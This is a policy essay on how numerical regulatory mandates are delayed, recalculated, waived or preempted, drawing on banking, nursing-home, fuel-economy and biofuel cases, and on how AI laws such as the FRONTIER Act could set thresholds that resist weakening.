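In April 2024 the US government issued a minimum staffing rule for nursing homes that take federal money. Each home would have to provide 3.48 hours of nursing care per resident per day, including 0.55 hours from registered nurses and 2.45 from nurse aides. It would also have to keep a registered nurse on site at all times. A home with 100 residents would need 348 hours of care a day, or 43.5 eight-hour shifts.

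The rule was to take effect in stages over five years. Homes in cities had until May 2026 to reach the 3.48-hour total and until May 2027 to meet the separate figures for nurses and aides. Rural homes had until 2027 for the total and 2029 for the separate figures. The government chose this schedule because nurses were scarce and about four in five homes would have had to hire more staff. It estimated the cost at about $43 billion over ten years.

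None of the hourly minimums took effect. Nursing-home groups sued, and in April 2025 a federal judge in Texas struck them down along with the round-the-clock nurse requirement. Congress had required a registered nurse for eight hours a day and otherwise "sufficient" staff, and the judge held that the agency could not replace that standard with its own figures. A judge in Iowa ruled similarly in June. In July, Congress barred the government from enforcing the minimums until the end of September 2034. The health department repealed them in December 2025, five months before the first one was due.

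The industry's case had some merit. A home that cannot find nurses may have to close beds, and the rule came with little money for the extra staff. Supporters could cite an estimate by University of Pennsylvania researchers that the rule would save about 13,000 lives a year. But residents could not know whether they were among those who would have lived longer, while the operator of every understaffed home could calculate what the rule would cost.

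A shorter phase-in might not have saved the rule, because the Texas judge found a legal flaw unrelated to timing. But it would have made repeal politically harder. If homes had already hired the staff, repeal would have meant visible layoffs and worse care for residents whose families could complain. Instead, Congress could count the postponement as a budget saving without any resident losing an existing nurse.

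### When delay leads to compliance

An early requirement makes companies invest and gives the public a protection it could lose. Carmakers had to meet an expensive, measurable requirement early on, even after they had won more time. Nursing homes had to assess their own staffing needs in 2024 but had two years before the first hourly minimum. Colorado's companies had no binding duty before the law's start date, so legislators could replace the law without taking away any protection that people were already using.

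It also helps a mandate if some company profits from it. Honda, the makers of catalytic converters and later Tesla all gained from tighter limits on car emissions. Few nursing homes would have gained from a staffing rule, since a well-staffed home often has no spare beds for its rivals' residents. AI developers are more like the carmakers, because a developer that passed a required test could advertise it. Testing firms would also want the work to continue.

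The effect of a delay also depends on the reason for it. California's batteries and Europe's standards really were late, and enforcing those rules on time would have cost a lot for little benefit. Such a delay can lead to compliance if somebody is responsible for supplying what is missing. The European regulation calls for the Commission to have its guidance ready in time, but companies that have seen one deadline move may doubt the next one. Colorado's legislators, by contrast, postponed their law because they could not agree on what it should require, so the extra months went into renegotiating it.

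These few well-known cases differ in much besides their timetables, but the car and nursing home cases suggest that the total length of a phase-in matters less than how much companies must do in its first year. By that measure, the FRONTIER Act is mixed. Incident reports could begin within about six months, once the department had set up a way to receive them, but outside assessments depend on a market that nobody is required to create.

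## How are numbers weakened after they become law?

Once a number is law, its opponents can persuade officials to raise, recalculate or waive it, or ask a court to strike it down. They can also get the fine for violating it removed, even if the number stays the same. In 2018 Congress raised the asset threshold for stricter supervision of American banks from $50 billion to $250 billion, and a bank that had lobbied for the change failed five years later. In 2025 Congress cut the fine for missing fuel-economy standards to zero. Most AI laws are too new to have such a history, but Congress and President Trump have repeatedly tried to displace state AI laws.

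### Raising the coverage threshold

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Dodd-Frank Act required the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, to set stricter standards for banking groups with at least $50 billion in assets. The standards covered capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses first) and liquidity (cash and easily sold assets a bank can use to repay depositors). They also included stress tests, which estimate how a bank would fare in a hypothetical crisis.

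The $50 billion threshold was easy to attack. At a Senate Banking Committee hearing in March 2015, the chairman, Richard Shelby, said that in five years no legislator or regulator had properly explained where it came from, according to the committee's *Examining the Regulatory Regime for Regional Banks* (2016). The lawyer Oliver Ireland cited an official study in which some banks above the threshold posed more than 100 times as much danger to the financial system as others. Senator Sherrod Brown defended the rules, saying they were never meant only for banks whose failure could bring down the whole system.

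Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), which served technology start-ups, was then approaching $50 billion. Its chief executive, Greg Becker, asked the committee to raise the threshold to $250 billion. He cited the bank's "low risk profile" and said the extra checks would use money it could otherwise lend, according to Mother Jones (2023). Jacobin's *Silicon Valley Bank’s President Pressed Lawmakers for Weaker Banking Regulations* (2023) reports that the bank spent more than half a million dollars on federal lobbying before Congress agreed. SVB had just passed $50 billion when the new threshold became law in May 2018, according to Fortune (2023). The Fed could still apply the standards to banks with $100 billion to $250 billion, and in 2019 it chose a lighter version for most of them.

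Congress could have raised the threshold more modestly by indexing it. Mark Olson, a former Fed governor, told the committee that such thresholds should rise with GDP or the size of the banking industry. US GDP grew by about 37% between 2010 and 2018, so indexing to GDP would have raised the threshold to about $69 billion. SVB's assets grew from $71 billion in 2019 to $211 billion in 2021, so the bank would soon have been far above an indexed threshold.

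SVB put much of its new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so customers had strong reason to leave at the first sign of trouble. On March 8, 2023, the bank announced a $1.8 billion loss on bonds it had sold. Customers withdrew over $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw another $100 billion on March 10, when California's regulator closed the bank.

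The Federal Reserve's April 2023 review compared the rules Silicon Valley Bank faced with those it would have faced without the 2018 law and the Fed's later changes.

| Requirement | Rules SVB faced | Rules without the changes |
|---|---|---|
| First stress test by the Fed | Due in 2024 | 2020 |
| The bank's own company-wide stress tests | None after 2018 | Twice a year |
| Liquid assets to cover 30 days of withdrawals in a crisis | Enough to pass the bank's own liquidity test, which SVB repeatedly failed | At least 100% under a standard formula as well; SVB had about 83% in February 2023 |
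| Unrealised losses on bonds it might sell | Excluded from capital | Included, cutting capital by $1.9 billion |

The review concluded that the changes had left a weaker framework for a bank like SVB, but the Federal Reserve accepted that stricter requirements "may not have prevented the firm's failure". To meet the full liquidity rule in February 2023, SVB would have needed about $14 billion more in liquid assets, a tenth of the $140 billion that customers withdrew or were about to withdraw. The rule might have helped more by forcing SVB to publish its ratio and fix the shortfall earlier. But SVB might have avoided the full rule by keeping its foreign business smaller, since that business was the only reason the rule would have applied.

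Others put more weight on different causes. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) blamed managers who pursued growth without controlling its risks, and supervisors who did not keep up with that growth. Davis Polk, a law firm that advises banks, points out that the inspector general linked the 2018 law to weaker supervision only for the period when SVB had between $50 billion and $100 billion in assets. The American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa From the Fed* emphasises inflation and the Fed's interest rate rises.

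An earlier Fed stress test might not have caught the problem either. The Congressional Research Service's *Silicon Valley Bank, Signature Bank, and P.L. 115-174* notes that interest rates on government bonds fell in the Fed's harshest 2022 scenario, whereas SVB lost money because they rose. The bank's own tests would have been more useful, because the old rules required it to examine risks specific to its business.

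Rosengren and Comati (2026), in *Failure of SVB Oversight*, trace the problem much further back, to 2009, when SVB had only $12.8 billion in assets but already held $6.3 billion in deposits that paid no interest and were largely uninsured. They argue that supervisors should have acted then and that the later loosening made the problem worse.

The higher threshold therefore removed several chances to catch SVB's problems but probably did not cause the failure by itself. Shelby was right that nobody had justified the $50 billion threshold, but that was not evidence for setting it at $250 billion. Both thresholds were based on size, while SVB was dangerous mainly because of its uninsured deposits and long-term bonds.

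### Cutting back on supervision

An agency can also weaken a rule by checking on companies less often. In July 2018 the Federal Reserve raised its threshold for closer supervision from $50 billion to $100 billion, which it says delayed that scrutiny of Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) by at least three years. Scheduled supervision hours at SVB fell by over 40% between 2017 and 2020, partly because of the pandemic, even though the bank was growing fast. Davis Polk notes that supervisors set staffing hours using a guide designed for small community banks, which made no allowance for rapid growth.

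Supervisors were also stretched across the whole system. From 2016 to 2022, the Fed's supervision staff shrank by 3% while the banking industry's assets grew by 37%, not adjusted for inflation, so each supervisor had on average about 41% more assets to watch.

Staff numbers were only part of the problem. The team assigned to SVB grew from about eight people to 20 in 2021, but the bank still had 31 unresolved supervisory findings when it failed, about three times as many as similar banks. Supervisors spent more than seven months preparing an agreement requiring the bank to fix its main weaknesses, but SVB failed before they delivered it. Staff told the Fed's reviewers they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to collect more evidence before acting. Randal Quarles, who had been in charge of supervision, disputed this and said he had urged staff to focus on serious dangers such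 as interest rate risk.

An AI regulator could face the same shortage with a far smaller staff. The federal AI testing centre's budget is about $15 million a year, which would pay for 60 employees at $250,000 each and leave nothing for computing.

### Recalculating the duty

A regulator can weaken a percentage requirement without changing the percentage, by reducing the total it applies to. Banks, for example, must hold capital equal to a set share of their risk-weighted assets, a total in which risky loans count for more than safe ones. A bank with $100 billion of loans, a risk weight of 50% and a 10% capital requirement must hold $5 billion. If regulators cut the risk weight to 40%, it must hold only $4 billion.

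American regulators have been arguing over such calculations since 2023. They want to implement what bankers call the "endgame", the last part of Basel III, an international agreement on bank capital that countries completed in 2017. Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026) describes the proposals of March 2026 as the second full attempt, after one in July 2023. In September 2024, the Fed's head of supervision, Michael Barr, had outlined a compromise.

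| Version | Estimated change in capital requirements for the largest banks |
|---|---|
| July 2023 proposal | 19% increase |
| September 2024 outline | 9% increase |
| March 2026 proposals | 4.8% decrease, including related changes to other capital rules |

A bank that originally needed $100 billion of capital would have needed $119 billion under the first version, $109 billion under the second and $95.2 billion under the third. The figures for the first and third versions come from MLex, a regulatory news service. The comparison is rough because the third figure also includes changes to stress tests and to the capital surcharge on the largest banks.

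The choice of what to include can even turn an increase into a decrease. Mondaq's *Loosening the Reins* reports that the 2026 Basel proposal alone would raise some banks' capital by an average of 1.4%. CU Times' *Regulators Propose Lower Capital Requirements for Large Banks Drawing Industry Response* (2026) reports a 2.4% decrease for large banks, probably because it counted a different part of the package. A politician could truthfully say that the same reform tightens or loosens the rules, and few voters could check.

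The law firm Debevoise (2026) says the 2023 version met "significant backlash". Banks, small businesses and non-profit groups complained that it would sharply reduce lending, and they reasonably pointed out that extra capital has a cost. The 2026 version also has some technical merit, because it would replace two parallel calculations with one and adjust the surcharge for inflation and economic growth, much as Olson wanted to do with the $50 billion threshold. Regulators could have made both improvements without reducing the total capital required.

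Parts of the package are stricter. Fox Rothschild's *Federal Reserve and Banking Agencies Announce Sweeping Overhaul of Bank Capital Rules* reports that regional banks would have to count unrealised gains and losses on bonds in their capital, phased in over five years from 2027. This would restore a rule that SVB had avoided. Even so, Holland & Knight (2026) reports that requirements would fall by 5.2% for regional banks and 7.8% for community banks. Freshfields' *Basel III Endgame Take Two* quotes the regulators as saying the proposals would "modestly reduce" requirements for large banks.

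The banks avoided an increase in required capital by defeating the 2023 proposal, whereas the 2026 version would lower the existing requirement.

A regulator could shrink the total used to calculate a spending floor for AI safety in the same way. If a developer spent $10 billion on R&D, $3 billion of it on chips that also serve customers, excluding those chips would cut a 10% floor from $1 billion to $700 million.

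### Removing the penalty

A 1975 US law requires each carmaker's new vehicles to reach a minimum average fuel economy. A company that missed the standard paid a fine for every vehicle it sold, based on how many tenths of a mile per gallon its average fell short. The rate per tenth was $5 at first and $5.50 from 1997, low enough that several European luxury carmakers regularly paid the fine instead of complying.

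In 2015 Congress told agencies to adjust old penalties for inflation, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration raised the fuel-economy penalty to $14 per car for each tenth of a mile per gallon below the standard. For a carmaker that sold a million cars averaging two miles per gallon below the standard, the fine would rise from $110 million to $280 million. The first Trump administration tried to delay the increase and then to cancel it, but a federal appeals court blocked both attempts, in 2018 and 2020. The Biden administration applied the higher rate from 2019 models onwards. Stellantis, which makes Jeep and Ram vehicles, paid about $190 million for its 2019 and 2020 models.

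In July 2025 Congress set the fine at zero in a large budget law. The agency then told carmakers it would not fine them for any models from 2022 onwards. The budget law left the standards in place, so a carmaker that missed them would still be breaking the law but would pay no fine.

Senate procedure probably influenced the choice of method. A budget bill can pass with a simple majority, but its provisions must affect federal revenue or spending. Cutting the fines qualified because fines bring in revenue, but changing the standards directly might not have.

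The change also hurt companies that had done more than the law required. They could sell credits to carmakers that fell short, but a credit is worth buying only if it costs less than the fine. With no fine, Tesla and other makers of electric cars lost most of that market. Many economists think a fuel tax would save petrol more cheaply than these standards do, but Congress did not replace the fine with anything. In December 2025 the administration also proposed lowering the standards for 2031 from about 50 miles per gallon to about 34.5.

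AI laws have the same weak point. The FRONTIER Act sets its ordinary penalty as a single figure, up to $1 million a day, and a later Congress could cut it to zero while leaving every reporting deadline and audit requirement in place.

### Waiving the quantity

Regulators sometimes have to lower a number because nobody can meet it. In 2007 Congress required fuel suppliers to use rising amounts of cellulosic biofuel, which is made from plant material such as stalks and wood chips. Congress expected the requirement to create an industry, but it also told the EPA to cut the target for any year in which the agency forecast that production would fall short.

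| Year | Target in the 2007 law, in gallons | EPA's requirement, in gallons |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 100 million | 6.5 million |
| 2012 | 500 million | 8.65 million, until a court struck it down |
| 2013 | 1 billion | 0.81 million, after a further cut |
| 2016 | 4.25 billion | 230 million |
| 2022 | 16 billion | 630 million |

Even the reduced figures were too high at first. For 2011, suppliers had to pay the government about $6.8 million for credits because they could not buy the fuel itself. In 2012, producers made only about 20,000 gallons of it. The American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's main trade group, sued. In January 2013 a federal appeals court ruled that the EPA had deliberately favoured high forecasts to encourage production. The court said the agency had to aim for accuracy, since fining refiners could not make another industry produce more.

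Much of the later growth came from a new definition. In 2014 the EPA began to count gas from landfills and similar sources as cellulosic fuel, and this gas soon made up most of the total. Companies could then meet the requirement with a fuel quite different from the one Congress had hoped to create.

These waivers greatly weakened the mandate, but they had a real basis, unlike another that the EPA issued in 2015. The agency cut that waiver's overall target for renewable fuel partly because too few filling stations could sell petrol with a high share of ethanol. A federal appeals court rejected that reasoning in 2017, because the law allowed a waiver when the supply of renewable fuel was inadequate, not when demand for it was. Congress had meant the targets to make companies sell more renewable fuel, but the EPA lowered the target because they had not done so.

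The same distinction would matter for AI audits. If Illinois had six qualified auditors in 2028 and ten developers to audit, it would be reasonable to excuse four developers for a year, but excusing them because their records weren't ready would reward them for failing to prepare.

### Challenging the number in court

The European Union's Digital Services Act makes the largest online platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, pay for their own supervision. The European Commission estimates its yearly costs and divides them among the services according to their number of users. No company pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income, and the others cover any shortfall from this cap. The first year's fees came to roughly €45 million.

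Meta and TikTok challenged their fees. Meta objected that loss-making companies paid nothing, however many users they had, leaving profitable companies to cover their share. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions setting both fees, but on a narrower ground. The Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions, and the court held that such an essential part of the calculation belonged in a delegated act, a more formal type of EU rule that the European Parliament and national governments can block.

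The court kept the fees in force for up to 12 months so that the Commission could adopt the method properly, and the companies did not get their money back immediately. The Commission called the problem purely formal. As in the American nursing-home cases, the court did not have to decide whether the number was good. Unlike the American agency, however, the Commission could repair its mistake.

A government could fund AI evaluation with a similar levy, but Meta's objection would be stronger there. A company with €1 billion in profit would pay at most €500,000. Birch, the imaginary start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI and sold nothing, would pay nothing, although testing its models would cost as much as testing a profitable rival's. A levy based on AI spending or training compute would better match the work of evaluation. It would also need a legally secure method for measuring that spending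 or compute, since a developer could sue over the method, as Meta and TikTok did over how users were counted.

### Displacing state laws

Federal preemption would remove the states' numerical mandates all at once. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to bar states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Senators considered a five-year compromise, then voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the ban from the budget bill. Tech Times reports that a second attempt, through the annual defence bill, also failed.

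President Trump then tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. The December 2025 order set up a Justice Department task force to challenge the laws in court. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome and to withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the states' thresholds and deadlines remained in force. But the threat of a lawsuit can make legislators more cautious, and the Justice Department joined xAI's case against Colorado in April 2026.

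| Attempt | What states would lose | Federal numbers in their place |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 budget bill | Power to enforce most AI laws for ten years, later five | None |
| December 2025 order | No law directly; some funding, and the cost of defending lawsuits | None |
| June 2026 draft | Laws specifically on AI development, for three years | Incident reports in 15 days; outside reviews every six months |
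| FRONTIER Act (July text) | Rules on transparency, audits and incident reporting | Incident reports in 72 hours; yearly audits, with six-monthly reviews for the very largest developers |

Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, told Tech Times that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The first two attempts clearly would not, but the later proposals are narrower and offer something in return for preemption.

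The July text passes it only in part. California's 15-day deadline would become 72 hours, while New York's and Illinois's would stay the same. The effect on the heavier duties depends on the company. Suppose a developer above the compute threshold earns $600 million a year and spends $250 million a year on AI. The states treat it as large, so it must write a safety framework. Its AI spending over 36 months is $750 million, below the federal spending threshold of $1 billion, so the FRONTIER Act would leave it with only the basic duties. A developer that earns $100 million a year and spends $500 million on AI would go from the basic duties to the heavier ones.

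Some state rules would have no obvious federal replacement. According to Saxena, Trahan's office said the June draft would displace a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on marking AI-generated content. The Future of Privacy Forum warns that the draft's distinction between developing a model and using it would be hard to apply, because many state laws cover both. A law on how a company offers its chatbot would probably survive, but one that required changes in training might not.

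Supporters of preemption make a fair point that a company training one model for the whole country cannot easily train it to 50 different standards. State legislators had introduced at least 1,561 AI bills by March 2026, but the burden so far is smaller than that count suggests, since most bills never pass and the three frontier laws use nearly the same numbers. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the June draft would turn today's state rules from a floor into a federal ceiling. If 72 hours or 10^26 operations proved to be the wrong figure, no state could set a stricter one, and any correction would have to come from Congress or the Commerce Department.

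The displacement of state powers could also outlast the federal duties that were supposed to justify it, because the July text has no clause restoring those powers if a court strikes down the duties. A developer that persuaded a judge to throw out the federal reporting rules could then have no reporting deadline at all.

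## What makes a numerical mandate harder to weaken?

A legislature can repeal any numerical mandate it has passed, so drafters can only make weakening it slower or harder. They can limit who may change the number, forbid changes in one direction, tie it to an index, or combine it with other tests. The longest record of such protections comes from American appliance standards, where a ban on weaker standards blocked an attempt to relax them in 2004, but officials and Congress have since found ways around it.

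### Who may change the number

The FRONTIER Act would let a new under secretary of commerce raise the bill's thresholds for compute, revenue and AI spending, but not lower them. Under the July text from the U.S. House of Representatives, this official would review the thresholds at least every two years and publish each decision with the reasons for it. An increase would take effect no sooner than 180 days after final publication.

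The official would have to choose the level that best covers developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and leaves out the rest, taking into account better algorithms and chips, training costs and inflation. If a review found that dangerous models now take only 3 × 10^25 operations to train, the official could not lower the threshold to match and could only publish a decision to leave it at 10^26.

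A summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan does not explain why officials could raise the thresholds but not lower them. The sponsors probably expected training to keep getting cheaper, so that a fixed compute threshold would cover a growing number of ordinary companies. They may also have wanted to reassure companies that an official could not extend the law to them without a vote in Congress. Critics want officials to be able to lower the compute threshold as well. Allowing only increases makes more sense for the revenue and spending thresholds, since inflation gradually reduces their real value.

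| Law | Who can change the compute threshold | Direction | Check on the power |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | The legislature, with yearly advice from the Department of Technology | Either | An ordinary bill, which the governor can veto |
| FRONTIER Act (July text) | The under secretary | Up only | Public comment and a 180-day delay |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | Either | The European Parliament or national governments can block the change |

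The European Commission can amend its threshold to keep up with technology. Parliament and the national governments then have three months to object, which they can extend by another three. As of early December 2026, the threshold was still 10^25. The EU can also correct mistakes for individual models. The Commission can designate a dangerous model below the threshold, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

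A regulator that can either tighten or loosen a numerical requirement could give in to pressure to loosen it. A law could guard against this by making loosening harder than tightening. For example, before raising a threshold, officials might have to test a sample of the models that the change would exempt from the law and publish the results.

### Forbidding weaker standards

Since 1987, US law has barred the Department of Energy from weakening efficiency standards for household appliances. In January 2001, in the last days of the Clinton administration, the department raised the minimum efficiency rating for new central air conditioners from 10 to 13, starting in 2006. The Bush administration tried to make it 12 instead. A unit rated 12 uses about 8% more electricity than one rated 13 for the same cooling.

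In 2004 a federal appeals court ruled that the ban had protected the stricter standard from the day the department published it, and the standard took effect on time. A ban like this is particularly useful during a phase-in because it protects a rule before anyone has to obey it.

In 2020 the department tried a different method. It put dishwashers with a normal cycle of an hour or less in their own category and set no standard for them. The Biden administration abolished the category in 2022. In 2024 another appeals court ruled that the department had not properly justified abolishing it, but did not decide whether the category had broken the ban.

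The ban also binds only the department, so Congress can still cancel its rules. In May 2025 President Trump signed resolutions cancelling several recent efficiency rules, including ones for tankless gas water heaters and commercial refrigerators. Congress had passed the resolutions under a law that lets it cancel a new rule by simple majority. That same month, the department proposed repealing or relaxing standards for many other products, which supporters of the standards say the ban forbids.

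An AI law could similarly stop an agency from lengthening a 72-hour reporting deadline or making audits less frequent. But the agency could still relax the rules the way the Energy Department did with dishwashers. For example, it could create a category of "research models" and exempt them from audits.

### Indexing

Inflation weakens a legal requirement set as a fixed dollar amount. American trucking companies that carry ordinary freight between states must have at least $750,000 of liability insurance, a figure that has not changed since 1985. Prices have roughly tripled since then, so a minimum that kept up with inflation would now be about $2.25 million. To weaken the requirement, insurers and trucking companies only had to prevent Congress or the regulator from raising the minimum.

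Inflation has the opposite effect on a coverage threshold, bringing in smaller companies. In 2000, Congress avoided that problem when it rewrote the rules on reporting mergers. It set the basic threshold at $50 million and had it rise with the size of the economy each year from 2005. By 2025 the threshold had reached $126.4 million without a new vote. Affected companies therefore have a reason to ask for indexing of a coverage threshold and to oppose indexing of a dollar duty.

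The FRONTIER Act requires the under secretary to consider inflation, among other factors, but does not make any adjustment automatic. If a law indexed a $500 million revenue threshold to inflation and prices rose by 3% a year, the threshold would be about $672 million after ten years.

A compute threshold is harder to index because no official statistic measures how efficiently developers train models. After two years, an index that assumed efficiency tripled every year would leave the threshold about 11 times higher than one that assumed it grew tenfold every year, so companies would lobby over the index instead of the threshold. A relative threshold like the one Kumar and Manning studied would not require an efficiency estimate, but the regulator would need to know how large the biggest training run was.

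### Joining tests with "or"

A law that covers only developers who exceed both of two thresholds is easier to weaken than one that covers developers who exceed either. Suppose a law sets one threshold at 10^26 operations and another at $1 billion of AI spending a year. After a few years of lobbying, the legislature raises the compute threshold to 10^27 and leaves the spending threshold alone. A developer that spends more than $1 billion a year but uses between 10^26 and 10^27 operations would then escape the law if it required both thresholds, but would still be covered if either were enough.

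| Developer | Largest training run | Yearly AI spending | "And": before → after | "Or": before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elm | 3 × 10^26 | $4 billion | Covered → not covered | Covered → covered |
| Fir | 6 × 10^25 | $2 billion | Not covered → not covered | Covered → covered |
| Hazel | 2 × 10^26 | $200 million | Not covered → not covered | Covered → not covered |

If the law joins its conditions with "and", a single amendment leaves it covering nobody. If it uses "or", the law still covers the two biggest spenders after that amendment, and opponents would have to win a second one to exempt them.

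The AI Kill Switch Act, which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July 2026, applies only to systems that meet both a training-cost test and a revenue test. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it would cover a system that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices, if the company offering it to others had earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Either test could leave out dangerous systems without any amendment to the law, because cloud prices may fall and a new system has no revenue from the previous year unless officials count it as part of an older product. The bill also covers only systems that companies offer to others, and OpenAI had not released the model involved in the Hugging Face break-in.

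Ball and Ramakrishnan expect a coverage test based on company spending to need fewer revisions than one based on a model, because the companies at the frontier change more slowly than their models do. They add that legislators without technical training can follow changes in companies more easily. Their sample text would cover anyone who spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development last year or plans to this year. Counting planned spending would bring in a fast-growing company before it had spent that much. A fixed dollar threshold will still become outdated if spending grows quickly. A company that spends $300 million and raises that by half each year would pass $1 billion in three years.

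They warn against making coverage depend on whether a model has a dangerous property, since that gives a developer a reason not to look for it. A law that includes a test-result trigger therefore needs someone other than the developer to run the test. Linking triggers with "or" can also increase opposition to the law, because the law then covers more companies, some of them harmless, and each may join the campaign against it.

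### When Congress does nothing

Weakening a federal mandate has less effect when states can keep their own stricter requirements. Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act would let stronger state laws stand alongside the federal one, Broadband Breakfast reported. If a later Congress lengthened the federal reporting deadline from 72 hours to 15 days, developers would still have to meet the 72-hour deadlines in New York and Illinois.

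But companies would then have to keep track of several laws. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, estimates that replacing state AI laws with a single national standard would leave the federal government about $600 billion better off through 2035, mostly from extra tax revenue as businesses adopt AI faster. The estimate relies on the group's assumptions about adoption and productivity.

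An expiry date can help either the companies or their regulators, depending on what expires. The federal system proposed by the advocacy group ARI would lapse after nine years unless renewed, so a deadlock would free the companies from it. Representative Pramila Jayapal's proposed National AI Charter Act would instead require AI companies to hold a federal charter and renew it every ten years, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). Congress would have to approve the charter of any company valued at $1 billion or more, so a deadlock could close a company that had done nothing wrong. This gives legislators great power over individual businesses and makes the proposal unlikely to pass.

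### Publishing what developers spend

A law could make developers publish their safety spending under a standard definition before requiring a particular amount. Legislators would then know roughly what a 10% minimum would cost, and anyone could see if a company cut its spending.

Outside finance, South Korea has since 2022 made many large companies publish what they spend on information security. When hackers stole data on more than 20 million SK Telecom customers in April 2025, journalists could point out that the company had reported spending about 60 billion won a year, half as much as its rival KT. Publishing the figures helped shame SK Telecom into spending more, and it promised 700 billion won over five years. But KT's higher figure did not show that it was secure. Later that year, criminals broke into its network too and made fraudulent payments from customers' accounts.

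An AI disclosure law would need at least two denominators, total compute and research compute, because a developer's safety share can differ greatly between them. It should also require companies to recalculate earlier years' figures whenever a definition changes. Otherwise a company could count additional activities as safety work and report the result as growth.

If developers expect legislators to later set a floor at the industry average, as South Korea did for banks, each has a reason to report a low figure. Legislators could prevent this by announcing the floor's level in advance, but they would lose much of the benefit of collecting the figures first.

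### Paying the regulator through fees

A legislature can weaken every number in a law by refusing to fund the agency that enforces it. Funding the agency through fees on the regulated companies offers some protection. If five very large developers equally split the $100 million a year that the FRONTIER Act's June draft proposed for its regulator, each would pay $20 million. That is about 0.6% of the $3.3 billion a year in AI spending needed to enter the bill's top tier.

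Drug companies have paid the Food and Drug Administration to review their products since 1992, and the agency used the money to hire reviewers and make decisions faster. A company can't refuse to pay a particular reviewer, but the fees expire every five years, and before each renewal the industry negotiates the agency's performance goals with it, including how quickly reviewers work.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, was designed so that its funding would be harder to cut. It draws its money from the Federal Reserve instead of asking Congress each year. Lenders challenged this arrangement and lost in the Supreme Court in 2024. The next year, after a change of majority, Congress lowered the cap on the bureau's funding from 12% to 6.5% of the Fed's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation.

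The fee formula also has to survive a lawsuit, which the EU's formula for Meta and TikTok did not.

### Tax credits, liability and insurance

A government can pay for safety research instead of requiring it. In March 2025 ARI began urging Republicans to put a 25% tax credit for AI security research in that year's budget bill. Axios reported at the time that Republicans had almost no interest in new rules on the industry, so an incentive would probably be easier to pass. The bill that became law in July did not include the credit.

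The conditions in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* would require a developer to spend more on qualifying research than in the previous year, publish its findings, and maintain a public plan for handling dangerous capabilities. Eight fields would qualify, including alignment, data privacy, fairness and collaboration between people and AI. The publication rule would let outsiders judge the work, but the list of fields is broad enough to cover a good deal of ordinary product development.

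The size of the reward is unclear. In Haykel's example, a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research exempts $10 million of its income from tax, an amount equal to 25% of the research cost. At the 21% federal corporate rate, that would save $2.1 million, or about 5% of the research cost. A true 25% credit would cut the tax bill by the full $10 million. A developer running at a loss would get nothing from either version, so Haykel suggests that the government could pay it the credit in cash or let it sell the credit to another company.

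The rule that spending must rise each year is meant to stop the government from paying for research that would have happened anyway. But if the credit applied to the whole amount, a developer that went from $40 million to $41 million would earn $10.25 million for spending $1 million more, then nothing the next year if it stayed at $41 million. Its best plan would be to raise spending by a tiny amount every year and never do a large project all at once.

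If the credit applied only to the increase in spending, an extra dollar this year would earn the company 25 cents. But it would also raise next year's baseline by a dollar, which would reduce next year's credit by 25 cents if the company kept its later spending plans. Congress made a similar mistake with its first research tax credit in 1981, which paid 25% of spending above the average of the previous three years. Each extra dollar earned 25 cents but reduced the credit by about 8 cents in each of the next three years. Congress replaced the moving baseline in 1989.

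A credit might last longer than a mandate because the companies that receive it will defend it. Congress renewed the research credit repeatedly and made it permanent in 2015. But recipients do not always win. The 2025 budget law that left out ARI's proposal also ended the tax credits for buying electric cars.

Liability works without a prescribed amount of safety spending. A developer that must pay for the harm it causes has a reason to spend on any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. But a company with $50 million cannot pay for $1 billion of damage, so it has too little reason to prevent damage on that scale. Legislators can also reintroduce a fixed number by capping damages. In 1975 California limited compensation for pain and suffering in medical malpractice cases to $250,000, and it did not raise the limit until 2023.

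Compulsory insurance would make money available for victims, and an insurer might inspect a developer's precautions before setting a price. But insurers have no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate that price, and some have begun to exclude AI from ordinary business policies. A minimum amount of cover would also be a numerical mandate, and inflation could erode it, as it has eroded the minimum for trucks.

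### The cost of durability

A number that is hard to weaken is also hard to correct. If a law required testers to use 50 million tokens per attempt and forbade any reduction, and a better method later found the same abilities with 5 million, developers would have to waste nine-tenths of the tokens. Congress avoided a larger version of this problem with its biofuel targets by letting officials waive them. A ban on reductions could also lead regulators to choose a weak number at the start, because they couldn't lower it later if it proved too high.

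The non-profit Fathom (2026) argues that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work." It prefers the FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers, who could update their methods as the technology changed. The government would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had approved turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the verifier had reported the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer ignored. Fathom developed this model of regulation and promotes it, so it has an interest in the bill.

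This approach goes out of date more slowly than a fixed test, but officials could weaken it without amending the text. Under the bill, precautions are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. An administration that was optimistic about AI could accept much weaker precautions than its predecessor, and outsiders would find this weakening harder to prove than a change from 72 hours to 15 days.

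The right protection therefore depends on how closely a number is tied to technology. Reporting a stolen model should take no longer in 2030 than in 2026, so a legislature could safely forbid an agency to lengthen the reporting deadline. A compute threshold or token budget needs someone with the power to raise or lower it, and it needs review more often than the FRONTIER Act's minimum of once every two years.
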